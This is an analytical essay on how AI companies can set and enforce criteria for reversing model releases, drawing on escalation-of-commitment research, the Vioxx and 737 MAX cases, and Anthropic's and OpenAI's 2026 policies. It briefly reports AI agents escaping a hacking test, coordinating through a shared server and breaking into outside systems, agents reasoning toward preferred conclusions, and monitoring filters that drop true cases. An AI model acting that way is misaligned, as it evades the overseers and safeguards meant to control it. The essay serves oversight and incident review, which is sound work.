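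Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw compared several other remedies in a 1992 experiment. Setting a minimum target in advance reduced people's commitment to a losing course. So did making failure less threatening and judging people on how they made the decision instead of how it turned out. A manager at an AI company could apply the last remedy by assessing release staff on whether they followed the agreed criteria, not on whether their model had incidents.

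Most of this research used invented companies. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon studied a real organization and found conditional support for separating responsibility for the first decision from responsibility for later ones. Biyalogorsky and colleagues also cite research on commercial lending in which changing the decision maker reduced the problem without eliminating it.

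#### When a stopping rule backfires

Liang (2021), in *The goal is attainable*, gave 128 MBA students a version of the valve case. About half of them read a rule that the valve had to reach a market share of at least 25%. After two years its share was 23.75%. Of the students who had read the rule, 72.6% chose to continue, compared with 50.8% of those who had not. The rule made the most difference to students who had played no part in the launch. In that group, 68.8% of those who had read the rule chose to continue, compared with 35.5% of those who had not.

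Liang attributes the effect to the minimum becoming a goal in itself. Students who saw that the valve had nearly reached the minimum rated the results as less bad and the company's objective as easier to reach. When Liang repeated the experiment with a minimum of 10% and an actual share of 9.5%, the overall difference was smaller and only marginally significant (60% against 42.9%), but it was again large among people who had not launched the product.

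These results contradict the 1997 study less than they seem to. Liang chose results that only just broke the rule, and the students could still ignore it. A team that sets a limit of six serious reports a week may likewise decide, after a week with exactly six, that the release is nearly fine. The team should therefore write into the criterion that a narrow breach counts, and name an action that follows without another debate about whether the limit was sensible.

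Companies may seldom write down what would reverse a decision. Liang cites a 2014 study in which no product team reported using stopping rules to avoid spending more on failing projects.

### Writing the criteria

Suppose a company is about to release an update to a chatbot that many people consult about their health. Its launch record might contain these criteria:

| Harm | Trigger | What happens | Who acts |
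|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging suicide or self-harm | One confirmed case | Rollout stops within four hours; new release decision within a day | On-call safety lead |
| Dangerous medical advice | Six serious reports in a week | New release decision within a day | Head of health safety |
| Flattery and agreement with false beliefs | Twice the old model's rate in a weekly sample | Rollout stays at its current stage until the team finds the cause | Head of model behavior |
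| A serious harm that fits no category | One report, if any employee asks for a review in writing | Someone outside the launch team investigates within two days | Deputy head of safety |

To choose the harms, the team can review complaints about the previous model, incidents at other companies and every risk the launch documents call acceptable. Calling a risk acceptable implies some limit, such as two cases a week but not twenty. For each harm, the team should ask what level would have made it refuse the launch if it had known. The people keenest to launch shouldn't set the final number, since the executives in the 1997 study got little benefit from the rules they wrote for themselves.

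Every criterion needs a named person who can stop the rollout without asking permission, and a deputy for nights and weekends. OpenAI's alert of June 27, 2026, for example, came on a Saturday. The record should also state what happens if nobody acts by the deadline. It is better for the rollout to stop by default, because otherwise a busy or reluctant manager can keep it going by doing nothing.

The count also depends on who rates the reports as serious, so the launch record should include two or three sample reports for each level of severity.

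#### Forecasts and doubts

Before the decision, each reviewer should privately write down how many serious reports she expects in the first month and how likely she thinks a rollback is. These forecasts make it harder for anyone to claim later that they had expected the trouble. Over time, they also show whether a team is too confident. If reviewers give each of 20 launches a 5% chance of a rollback, they should expect about one rollback. If those odds are right and the launches are independent, the chance of four or more is less than 2%.

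People who oppose the launch should record what they expect to see if they are right. The complaint that the GPT-4o update "felt" slightly off, for instance, is hard to use as a criterion. But a tester could have also predicted that users would soon post examples of the model praising bad ideas, and the team could have watched for those posts. If they appeared, the team would have known that the tester had noticed something real.

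A premortem, an exercise popularized by the psychologist Gary Klein, can bring out doubts that nobody has volunteered. Team members imagine that the launch has already failed and write down why. In a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell and colleagues, people came up with more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain. More reasons aren't necessarily better ones, though, and a premortem can become a routine that only makes the team feel thorough.

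Biyalogorsky and colleagues similarly recommend having decision makers document how they might be wrong. They warn that this is unlikely to correct a belief that didn't come from analysis. A reviewer who likes a model because she enjoyed talking to it for three weeks may write an excellent list of risks and still like it just as much. The list is most useful if, before the meeting ends, the team turns its most plausible entries into criteria for reversing the decision.

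#### Stages and the way back

Releasing a model to a small share of users first limits the harm from faults that the tests missed. It also lets the team stop at 5% of users without taking the model away from everyone. In May 2025, OpenAI planned to add an optional "alpha" phase for some launches, in which interested users would try a model and comment on it before release.

A release to a small share of users can reveal common faults but often misses rare ones. Suppose that, across all users, a sound release would bring two serious reports a week and a faulty one six. At 5% of users, the team should expect 0.1 reports a week from the sound release and 0.3 from the faulty one. The chance of a week with no reports is then 90% for the sound release and 74% for the faulty one. If the team initially put the chance of a serious fault at 5%, a week without reports should lower that estimate only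 to about 4%. A team that moves to the next stage because "nothing came up" has therefore learned very little about rare harms.

Flattery is a common fault, but OpenAI missed it in a small trial of the GPT-4o update because the company mainly measured whether users liked the model. Each stage needs a measure that would give a different result if the feared harm were present.

The team should also check that it can still restore the previous model. OpenAI needed around 24 hours to restore the earlier GPT-4o because it had to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. A company that has deleted the old model, or reassigned the computing capacity needed to run it, might need much longer. Customers may also have built products that depend on features only the new model has. The safest check is to practice a rollback on a small share of users before the full launch.

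A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, can't recall the copies people have downloaded, so the criteria for reversing the decision have to apply to a trial period before publication.

### Choosing the number

A trigger based on a count will sometimes fire when nothing is wrong and sometimes miss a real fault. If separate incidents occur independently and at a steady average rate λ per week, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly k reports:

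P(k) = λᵏ × e^(−λ) ÷ k!

Suppose that an average of two serious reports a week is acceptable, an average of six is not, and the trigger is six or more reports in a week. If the true rate is two, the trigger will be met in 1.7% of weeks, so the chance of at least one false alarm over 26 weeks is 1 − 0.983²⁶, or about 35%. If the true rate has risen to six, the trigger will be met in the first week 55% of the time and within two weeks 80% of the time.

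| Trigger (reports in a week) | False alarm in any one week | At least one false alarm in half a year | Catches a rate of six in the first week | Catches it within two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.3% | 75% | 71% | 92% |
| 6 | 1.7% | 35% | 55% | 80% |
| 7 | 0.5% | 11% | 39% | 63% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 45% |

The right number depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If the trigger only starts a day's investigation, a false alarm every few months does little harm, and five or six would be reasonable. If it starts an automatic rollback that disrupts millions of users, the team will want a higher number, but a real fault may then go on for weeks. At six serious reports a week, about one more will come in during a rollback that takes a day, compared with six if the team misses the fault in the first week.

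A low trigger with a mild first step is usually better, because one bad week is seldom conclusive. If the team put the chance of a serious fault at 5% before launch, exactly six reports in the first week would raise it to 41%, and a second week with six would raise it to 90%. Five reports in the first week, just short of the trigger, would still raise the chance from 5% to 19%, so a reviewer who then writes "below threshold, no concern" is making a mistake.

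Counting reports over a longer period can reduce both false alarms and missed faults. A trigger set at nine reports in two weeks has about a 25% chance of a false alarm in half a year. If a fault raises the rate to six reports a week over the full two weeks, the trigger catches it in that time 84% of the time. But if the fault begins halfway through a two-week period, the quiet first week lowers the total and makes the trigger less likely to go off.

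Reports prompted by the same news story aren't independent and can distort these numbers, so the team should count separate incidents instead of messages. A team that tracks ten harms with a trigger like this one has a 99% chance of at least one false alarm in half a year, and may start to ignore all the alarms. If usage doubles, an acceptable release will bring four reports a week, and a trigger at six will fire falsely in 21% of weeks. Setting the trigger per million conversations avoids having to change it later, when the team may have a reason to want it higher.

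#### Harms too rare or too new to count

For some harms, a single confirmed case should be enough to stop the rollout while someone investigates. If a chatbot helps one person plan a killing, a second case adds little to the argument for reviewing the release. The company should stop the rollout even though investigators may find that an older model would have behaved the same way.

It is also hard to learn much from seeing no cases of a rare harm. To be 95% confident that the harm happens in fewer than one in a million conversations, a team needs about 3 million conversations without a case. It also needs a reliable way to detect cases. The company may never hear of a harm that happens mostly offline, such as someone quietly stopping their medication.

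Teams can count warning signs instead. A company worried about biological weapons might count how often users get past its filters, whether or not they learn anything dangerous. But the link between the warning sign and the harm is usually a guess, and people can grow used to warning signs, as NASA did with damage to the space shuttle's O-rings.

New kinds of harm are the hardest to write criteria for, since nobody can set a threshold for something they haven't thought of. In 2026, agents in a hacking test at OpenAI used a shared server as a message board, which few people would have listed beforehand as a reason to stop the test. The last row of the criteria table is meant to cover such cases by letting any employee require someone to investigate, without defining the harm in advance. Employees could misuse that power, so the team may want to limit how much work a request can create, though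 a two-day investigation is a small burden for most launches.

### Criteria too vague to fire

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI committed to "blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even if measures such as A/B tests look good. Testers' unease could then block a launch even if users liked the new model. The company also promised to publish known limitations with every update, even small ones.

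But the commitment doesn't specify how many testers have to object, how strongly, or who decides whether their objections are enough. The people who want the launch may also be the ones who judge the objections. They could listen to the testers, conclude that their doubts are minor and release the model without breaking the commitment.

A more specific rule might require a delay if three of twelve expert testers independently describe the same problem. The launch would then wait until someone who didn't build the update had designed and run a test for that problem. This rule would sometimes delay a good model for a week, but people could check afterwards whether the company had followed it.

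The clearest public sign that OpenAI may have kept its promise is that it canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. But the company was under intense scrutiny by then, and the researchers who objected may have had test results as well as impressions. One canceled launch also can't show how often OpenAI launched a model despite its testers' doubts. To show that, the company would have to publish how many launches its testers objected to and what it did in each case.

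### Criteria that change when they matter

A company that sets conditions for itself in advance may also want to change them later. This could happen with the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The policy lists capabilities, such as helping people make biological weapons, that call for stronger protections once a model has them. These thresholds mostly concern what a model can do, not what users report about it.

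Anthropic changed two of them in the spring of 2026. One concerned AI that speeds up AI research. Version 3.0 had described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". According to Anthropic (2026), readers pointed out that this could refer to either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. In April the company clarified that it meant the pace. In the current policy's example, a normal year brings a ninefold gain from more computing power and better methods, so doubling the pace would bring two years' gains, or 81-fold (9 × 9), in one year.

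That revision made the threshold easier to apply. The current wording covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed. Other parts still rely on judgment, such as whether it is "plausible" that AI caused much of the acceleration.

The other revision, in May, is harder to assess. The threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons had covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts such a project would otherwise need. As The Next Web noted, Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that its models may give such people significant help but don't meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, the company might have had to conclude that its models had crossed the threshold.

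Anthropic said it changed the wording to "better track the threat model of concern", and the new wording may well do that. A good textbook can significantly help a weapons team, so a threshold of significant help might not separate dangerous models from merely useful ones. A shortage of experts is a more specific obstacle, and a model that removes it would clearly matter. However, a company that wanted to avoid crossing its own threshold would probably give a similar reason, and the published explanation is too short to show which motive led to the change.

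Under the current policy, crossing the threshold would require Anthropic to extend protections to more uses, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and share recommendations with policymakers. It would not have forced Anthropic to withdraw a model. These modest consequences make it less likely that Anthropic moved the threshold to avoid them. They also mean that keeping to the old wording would have been a fairly small burden.

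Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the new weapons threshold describes a reasonable main scenario, but worries that it leaves out other ways AI could help. More broadly, he no longer takes such documents literally. If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, he expects a leading developer to change the threshold or find a way around it. He also expects a developer to treat a plainly risky model as having crossed a threshold even when it technically hasn't.

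Mowshowitz would like companies to honor their thresholds even when they think a case shouldn't count, because people in a rush to release a model will find reasons why their case is different. A commitment that applies only when the company still agrees with it adds nothing to the company's judgment at the time of release. He does say that Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have made good decisions so far about what to release.

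### Keeping room to revise

Some criteria turn out to be wrong, and a company that can never loosen a rule will be afraid to make it strict. Mowshowitz accepts this argument but thinks the bar for changes is too low, especially when an event is pending.

The original version of Anthropic's policy required evaluations every three months. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round three days late because its staff had used the time to improve the tests, which probably made the results better. The company then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. That was a large change in response to a three-day delay, and a rule allowing short, recorded extensions would have solved the same problem.

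The February 2026 rewrite went much further. Earlier versions had committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other companies did. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* defends revision, arguing that being honest about a company's constraints is better than keeping commitments it won't follow. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

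Both points are fair. A company should probably make fewer commitments before launch so that it can keep more of them. The same applies to a small team's incident criteria. If nobody believes that the company would withdraw a popular model after six complaints, it should instead write down that it will hold a new decision meeting, and then hold one.

The team can also agree in advance on how to change a criterion. Anyone should be able to make a criterion stricter immediately, but a looser version should apply only to the next release and need approval from someone who isn't responsible for the launch. The record should keep the old wording, the new wording and the reason for the change. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of most new versions of its policy, so outsiders can compare them.

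Before approving a looser criterion, the team should apply it to past incidents. If it would have missed two of the last five incidents that led to a rollback, the team needs a better reason for the change than the inconvenience of the old threshold. The team can also report results under both criteria for as long as the current release is in use. For example, Anthropic could state whether each new model would have crossed its old weapons threshold as well as the new one.

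Sometimes a criterion is plainly wrong when it fires. Usage may have doubled overnight, for example, so that six reports no longer mean much. The team should still stop the rollout, hold the meeting, and correct the number afterwards. If the explanation is good, the meeting will be short and the team will lose a few hours. If the team skips the meeting because everyone is sure the alarm is false, it will be relying on the judgment that the criterion was supposed to check.

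## After launch: who rates the reports and who decides again

A reversal criterion such as six serious reports in a week works only if someone counts the reports and rates them fairly. The steps below follow a report from its arrival to a new release decision. Most are untested at AI companies, so the reasons for them come from experiments, other industries and arithmetic.

### From arrival to decision

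Reports reach an AI company in several places, and if each team keeps its own list, nobody can tell whether three teams have seen three problems or the same one. A single log should record when each report arrived, where it came from, its original wording, and which other reports describe the same incident. Adding a report should take a minute or two, because people who face a long form will leave out the doubtful cases.

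A single log also lets the team estimate how many incidents it is missing. If monitors found 40 incidents last month and users reported 30, with 12 on both lists, then users reported 30% of the incidents that monitors found. If users reported the same share of all incidents, there were about 100, and the log contains only 58. Biologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. The estimate will be too low if dramatic incidents are easier for both users and monitors to notice, which is likely.

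#### The severity rating

The person who rates a report should not have approved the release, written the case for it or built the model. The experiments on self-persuasion and prior preference suggest that writing the case or building the model may bias a rater as much as approving the release. A company with several launch teams can have each team rate reports on another team's model, but it should change the pairings often, since two teams that always rate each other may become lenient.

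For reports that might be serious, two people can rate each one separately and the team can act on the higher rating. Suppose 20 of 1,000 reports are serious, and each rater misses a fifth of those and overrates a tenth of the others. One rater would catch 16 serious reports and raise 98 false alarms. Two raters would catch about 19 and raise about 186 false alarms. The second rater helps less if both tend to miss the same reports, as they might if both admire the model.

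The company can also hide the model's name, the date and whether the release is still in use. In a 2006 study by the psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues, five fingerprint experts re-examined pairs of prints they had each matched years earlier. This time they were led to believe the prints came from a famous mistaken match. Four of the five changed their conclusion. The sample was tiny, but the experts saw the same prints both times.

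A rater needs to know how common a problem is and what the model is for, so the company shouldn't hide everything from her permanently. She can rate the report without that information, then see it and rate the report again, giving a reason for any change. Forensic scientists call a similar procedure sequential unmasking. If her second ratings are usually lower and her reasons seldom mention the problem's frequency or the model's use, the company has found a likely case of discounting without running a special study.

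#### Time limits and running totals

A reviewer can avoid an unwelcome conclusion by asking for more evidence indefinitely. A time limit prevents this by referring the report upward if nobody has confirmed a cause or written a reason for dismissing it. Every report might get a first rating within a day, or within half an hour if it mentions a death or a break-in. After that, the limits could look like this:

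| Severity | Referred upward after | Goes to | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5: death, grave injury or a major security breach | 2 hours | On-call safety lead | Rollout stops |
| 4: serious harm to one person | 1 day | Head of safety | Rollout stays at its current stage |
| 3: moderate harm, or a near miss | 1 week | Weekly safety meeting | Report stays on the agenda |
| 1–2: minor | No limit | Nobody | Report still counts in the running total |

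The running total should cover each type of harm. One simple method is to score a report by how many times it doubles the odds of a serious fault. A likelihood ratio of 2 scores one point, a ratio of 4 scores two, and a copy of an earlier report scores nothing. A release that began with a 5% chance of a serious fault reaches even odds after about 4.2 points. Three independent reports, each with a ratio of 4, would take the release past that point and could trigger a review, even if a different person read each one.

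#### Dismissals and the new decision

A reviewer who dismisses a report should write down why, what she checked and what would change her mind. If she thinks the problem is rare, she should say how many conversations she searched. For trivial reports, choosing a reason from a short list is enough.

She should know about this rule before she rates anything. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research on accountability in 1999 and found that people think more carefully when they expect to explain themselves to someone whose views they don't know. If people have already taken a position when they learn they must explain it, they tend to defend it. A manager who demands reasons for last month's dismissals may therefore get better excuses without the ratings improving.

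If the reports meet a reversal criterion, the company needs to decide again whether to release the model. The people who approved it should attend to answer questions, but some of the voters should be new. Bringing in a new decision maker was the most effective remedy in the experiment on executives with a failing product. The new voters should also not be known enthusiasts for the model.

The chair's wording also affects who has to provide evidence. If the chair asks "Should we withdraw this model?", keeping it is the default and the critics have to prove their case. Both sides need evidence if the question is "Knowing what we know now, would we release it today?" Withdrawal also causes problems, such as broken products for customers, and participants should consider these separately after they have answered the safety question.

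### Vioxx and the office without authority

The painkiller Vioxx is a well-known test of whether the people who approve a product should also decide what to do about later reports. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Vioxx, made by Merck, in May 1999. The VIGOR trial tested Vioxx against an older painkiller, naproxen, in about 8,000 patients. By the end of 2000 the FDA knew that 20 patients on Vioxx had had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen.

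Merck argued that naproxen protects the heart. To explain the whole difference in heart attacks, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of them, far more than aspirin does. The trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether Merck was right. Vioxx's label carried the warning from April 2002, and Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after another trial found that patients taking it had about twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events as patients taking a placebo.

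That November, David Graham, a scientist in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety, testified to the Senate Finance Committee. He estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. He blamed the FDA's structure, in which the office that approved a drug also decided whether to act against it later. When a safety problem arose, he said, that office's usual reaction was "denial, rejection and heat". He also said managers had pressured him to change the conclusions of his own study of Vioxx.

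Graham's account closely fits the hypothesis about approvers, but he was in open conflict with the people he described. Sandra Kweder, from the office that approved new drugs, told the same hearing that the FDA had worked vigorously with Merck to investigate the risk and inform doctors. The FDA also had no power at the time to order a label change and had to negotiate one, so an independent monitor with the same legal powers would have faced the same delay.

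The FDA had already separated monitoring from approval, since Graham worked in a different office from the reviewers who had approved Vioxx, but his office could only advise them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2006 that the safety office had no independent authority to act and had gone through eight directors in ten years.

The Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, published *The Future of Drug Safety* the same year. Senators Charles Grassley and Christopher Dodd had proposed a separate center for monitoring drugs on the market. The institute instead recommended putting a member of the safety office on the review team for each new drug, and giving the two offices joint authority over safety decisions after approval. It also wanted the FDA to review all the safety data on each new type of drug within five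 years of approving it. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to require new safety warnings on labels.

Joint authority can mean that both offices must agree before the agency restricts a drug, which gives the approvers a veto. It can also mean that either office can impose a temporary restriction, so the safety staff can act on a serious report even when the approvers doubt it. An AI company that copies the arrangement should write down which version it is adopting.

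Adding up the trial results as they came in might have helped as much as a new structure. In 2004, Peter Jüni and colleagues pooled the Vioxx trials in the order their results had become available and found that, by the end of 2000, patients on Vioxx had had about 2.3 times as many heart attacks as patients in the comparison groups. The estimate rested on only 52 heart attacks, and its 95% confidence interval ran from about 1.2 to 4.3. Although the size of the danger was still uncertain, the evidence was enough to make a new decision reasonable almost four years before the withdrawal.

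### The 737 MAX and the estimate of 15 crashes

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from one sensor. Nine days later, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft, ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond.

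In early December, FAA staff estimated that leaving the software unchanged would lead to about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, even if 99 out of 100 crews handled the fault correctly. The House transportation committee made the estimate public a year later. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on new software, and on March 10, 2019, a second one crashed, this time in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

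The estimate of 15 crashes covered about 4,800 aircraft over several decades. If the period was 40 years, that implied about one crash for every 12,500 aircraft-years of service. Around 350 aircraft were in service that winter, so the chance of a crash in the next six months would have been about 1.4%. An official could therefore take the estimate seriously and still believe there was time for a repair.

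That reasoning relied too heavily on the estimate. By the time of the Lion Air crash, the whole fleet had been in service for only about 150 aircraft-years. At the estimated rate, the chance of a crash so early was about 1%, so the crash was evidence that the true risk was much higher. The new instructions to pilots should have reduced that risk, but by an unknown amount.

FAA staff did not play down the danger, so a more independent rater would have changed little. The FAA needed a rule requiring stronger action than a notice to pilots when the danger was rated that high. A reversal criterion serves this purpose.

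The response to the second crash fits the hypothesis about approvers somewhat better. China's regulator grounded the MAX on March 11 and the European Union's on March 12. The FAA, which had led the original certification, waited until March 13, when it cited new evidence from the crash site and satellite data. But Boeing is an American company, so national interest could also explain why the FAA acted later. The FAA may also have waited two days for data out of ordinary caution.

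### What separation costs

The people who approved a model know how it usually behaves, which tests it went through and which faults they decided to accept. A separate rater who lacks this knowledge may treat a harmless quirk as an emergency or, worse, miss a serious fault because the report looks technical. She can reduce this problem by rating the report first and then sending the launch team written questions, so that their answers inform her judgment without replacing it.

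The Institute of Medicine's solution was to have a safety specialist take part in the original review. The specialist gains expertise but spends months hearing the case for approval, and may come to believe it. An AI company can keep much of the benefit by having someone who reviewed one model rate reports on another, since that person already knows how reviews work.

Separation also takes time. If a new rater needs two days to understand a fault that is producing six serious reports a week, one or two more people will report serious harm in that time. For the most severe reports, the team should therefore stop the rollout before debating the rating.

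The most serious harm comes when a company appoints independent raters but gives them no power. Executives can then point to a careful safety process while the launch team still makes every decision. Capable people also tend to leave jobs where nobody acts on their work, which may partly explain the turnover at the FDA's safety office.

One remedy is to let the rater take a small step on her own authority, such as holding a staged rollout at its current share of users for 48 hours. A mistaken hold would delay the rollout by two days, so managers have little reason to demand proof beforehand. Somebody outside the launch team should also decide her pay and promotion.

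A company with six employees can't do much to separate the people who rate incident reports from those who approved the release, because everyone will have worked on it. It can still hide the model's name from raters, ask for ratings in private before any discussion, and send the hardest cases to a reviewer outside the company.

### Assigned critics and real dissenters

Many organizations appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the group's preferred option whatever she thinks of it. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers, 2001) compared three versions of this technique with real disagreement. Groups with a member who really disagreed came up with more and better ideas than groups with any of the three versions.

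A group may not feel obliged to answer a colleague who is only playing a part. In related work, Nemeth and colleagues found signs that a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for their original view. If that happened in an incident meeting, members would leave more confident in their view and believe they had heard the other side.

An assigned critic may still be better than none. In 1990, Charles Schwenk pooled earlier experiments and found that groups made better decisions with a devil's advocate than when they relied on an expert's advice alone. But in 2002, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that real dissent did more than an assigned critic to reduce groups' preference for articles that supported their own view.

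The chair of a new release decision should therefore invite the people who opposed the launch, even if they have moved to other teams. If nobody opposed it, the chair can ask everyone for a private estimate of the chance of a serious fault and let the most worried person speak first. People in these experiments met once and had no careers at stake, so a real dissenter at work may need protection that a devil's advocate does not.

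#### Challenging a safety case

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people who did not write the safety case, from inside and outside the company, should have the explicit goal of finding flaws in it. The paper argues that this is needed because developers inevitably have blind spots about their own systems. It calls each doubt about the argument a defeater.

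A challenger of this kind has an assigned role, like a devil's advocate, but her objections are easier to settle because she disputes a specific claim that the authors can test, such as "the filters catch 99% of attempts". Barrett and colleagues did not test whether challengers reduce bias, but they worked through part of a safety case on cyberattacks in which seven components all had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a company would need to be about 99.3% confident in each component, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. They doubt that companies can often reach that level.

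After launch, staff can link each incident report to the component it casts doubt on and use the same arithmetic to update confidence in the conclusion. If a report lowers confidence in one of the seven components from 99.3% to 80%, confidence in the conclusion falls from 95% to about 77%. A reviewer who sees the report as a minor problem with one filter might not notice that the original case for release no longer holds.

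One Anthropic team wrote the *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, on the danger that the company's models might undermine its work. A separate internal stress-testing team and the outside evaluator METR each reviewed it. The writers largely agreed with the reviews but did not accept every concern. They did not have to satisfy the reviewers before publishing, and they released the report and both reviews without waiting to resolve the disagreements. Readers could then judge the objections for themselves, which is more useful than a compromise that hides them.

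### AI agents as reviewers

An AI agent did not approve the release, has no career at stake, and can read far more than any team. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 481 million transcripts for cases like those in which the company's models had broken into outside systems. A simple scan for web addresses and other signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. At five minutes each, one person working full time would have needed about 400 years to read them.

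The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. Finding all four is encouraging but not conclusive, because a search that caught only 80% of such incidents would still find all four about 41% of the time.

The search that found the first three incidents relied on an AI agent, which overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found the missing set in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and it contained the fourth incident, from January 2026.

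Speed also creates a problem for the people who check the results. Zvi Mowshowitz, summarizing Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, writes that staff read about 50 suspicious records of internal AI use a week. An automatic second stage filters the records before staff see them, which cuts false alarms about 185-fold, but in two tests it also removed most of the true cases.

That can still be worthwhile. If the first stage flags 9,250 harmless records and 20 harmful ones, staff who read 50 at random will probably find none of the harmful ones. If the second stage leaves 50 harmless records and 9 harmful ones, they can expect to find seven or eight. Mowshowitz worries that the harmful records it discards may have something in common. If the second stage always discards the same kind of misbehavior, staff will never see it.

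#### Identical data, different conclusions

AI agents can also judge the same evidence differently depending on what they already believe. Yang, whose study also found one agent choosing its method to suit the result, ran four agents 1,800 times on problems in medicine, elections and war. Within each subject, only the labels on the numbers changed. For example, the same election returns were labeled as coming from the United States in some runs and Venezuela in others. In all three subjects, the agents as a group more often reported a cancer risk, election fraud or a likely military victory when they had rated it more probable beforehand.

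Agents, like human reviewers, can reasonably start from different beliefs, but a company rarely knows what an agent believed before it read the report. An agent that came to believe during training that its developer's models are safe might rate reports about them leniently, though the study did not test this.

The medical data contained a real harm, which the agent GLM-5.2 found in every run about alcohol but in only 12% of the runs about a vaccine. Clearer instructions raised the vaccine figure to 28% when Yang specified which effect to estimate, and to 46% when he also explained that two of the measurements came after the exposure. That was still 54 percentage points below the figure for alcohol. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better, as its yes-or-no conclusions did not depend on the labels in medicine or war and depended on them only somewhat for elections.

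A company can run a similar check on an AI reviewer by giving it each report twice, once naming the real model and once naming a competitor's. The company should also give the reviewer the severity guide and tell it which facts count. If the ratings differ depending on the name, the company should hide the name from the reviewer, as it should from a human rater.

Developers often use their own models to rate reports. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an online critique of Anthropic's report on that model, warns that reviewers from the same model family may agree because they share assumptions. Newer models seem to show little outright favoritism. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of another Anthropic model report, Anthropic tested whether Claude models rated transcripts higher when told that Claude had written them. The difference was less than 0.2 points on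 a 10-point scale for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, though the older Haiku 4.5 showed clear favoritism. That test would not detect a shared blind spot, because the model would miss the fault regardless of who it thought had written the transcript.

Anthropic named motivated reasoning as one of two flaws in its models' behavior that contributed to the 2026 break-ins. If a company uses the same models to review incidents, they may have the flaw they are meant to detect.

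#### Claude's 24-minute review

Anthropic went further in August 2026 and had Claude review the company's own judgment, then published the review in the section of its risk report on misaligned models. According to The Next Web, Anthropic gave an instance of its model Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, internal documents and the company's code. Anthropic asked the model whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew, or redacted too much, and the review took 24 minutes.

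The review began by stating a conflict of interest: "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models". It called the draft candid and largely faithful, then made three criticisms. One section was more reassuring than the full record justified. The argument relied on a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training, but that mechanism had failed repeatedly, and some test material had leaked into the training data. Anthropic had also blacked out the whole account of one incident when it could have published a less detailed version. Claude considered that incident among the most informative about how Anthropic's models behave.

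Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, with more time, it would have been worthwhile to address the first two in more detail. It published the report anyway, with the incident still blacked out.

Claude's review was valuable partly because Claude could consult records that outsiders rarely see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Claude's criticisms were also specific, and unwelcome enough to suggest that it wasn't simply flattering Anthropic. But Anthropic trained Claude, chose the question and decided what to do with the answer. Outsiders also can't tell how much of the record Claude read in 24 minutes, or whether a second run would have raised the same points.

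Like the FDA's safety office, Claude could advise but not decide. A company that wants more from such a review could run it several weeks before publication and require a named person to answer each criticism in writing. The company could also give the same records to another developer's model, though it may be reluctant to share them.

### OpenAI's plan for a central response

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would centralize its response to incidents. It planned to add a procedure for misaligned behavior to its existing safety incident plan. The procedure would define which behaviors staff must escalate, such as attempts to get past a boundary or unauthorized coordination between agents, and how they should respond at each level of severity. It would cover employees' observations as well as automated alerts, and specify which teams must take part.

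It would also settle who can pause an activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart. The power to approve a restart may matter most, because the agents got out again soon after OpenAI resumed its hacking tests in July.

Under the plan, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect worrying behavior in a model's written reasoning and actions. The most severe alerts page them at any hour. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In August it was still working on a way to stop tests automatically when nobody answers.

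Under this rule, staff no longer have to prove that something is wrong before they stop a test. The rule might have changed the June 27 decision to let the hacking test continue, since the list of examples now includes unauthorized coordination between agents. However, the June alert came from a security tool, and the 30-minute rule as published covers alerts from the monitors that read a model's reasoning. The result would depend on whether OpenAI's new severity levels treat the two kinds of alert alike.

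The plan does not require the people who respond to alerts to be different from those who approved the test, so a researcher who designed an experiment could still declare an alert false. The plan also concerns misaligned behavior, so it may do little for a complaint about bad medical advice in ChatGPT.

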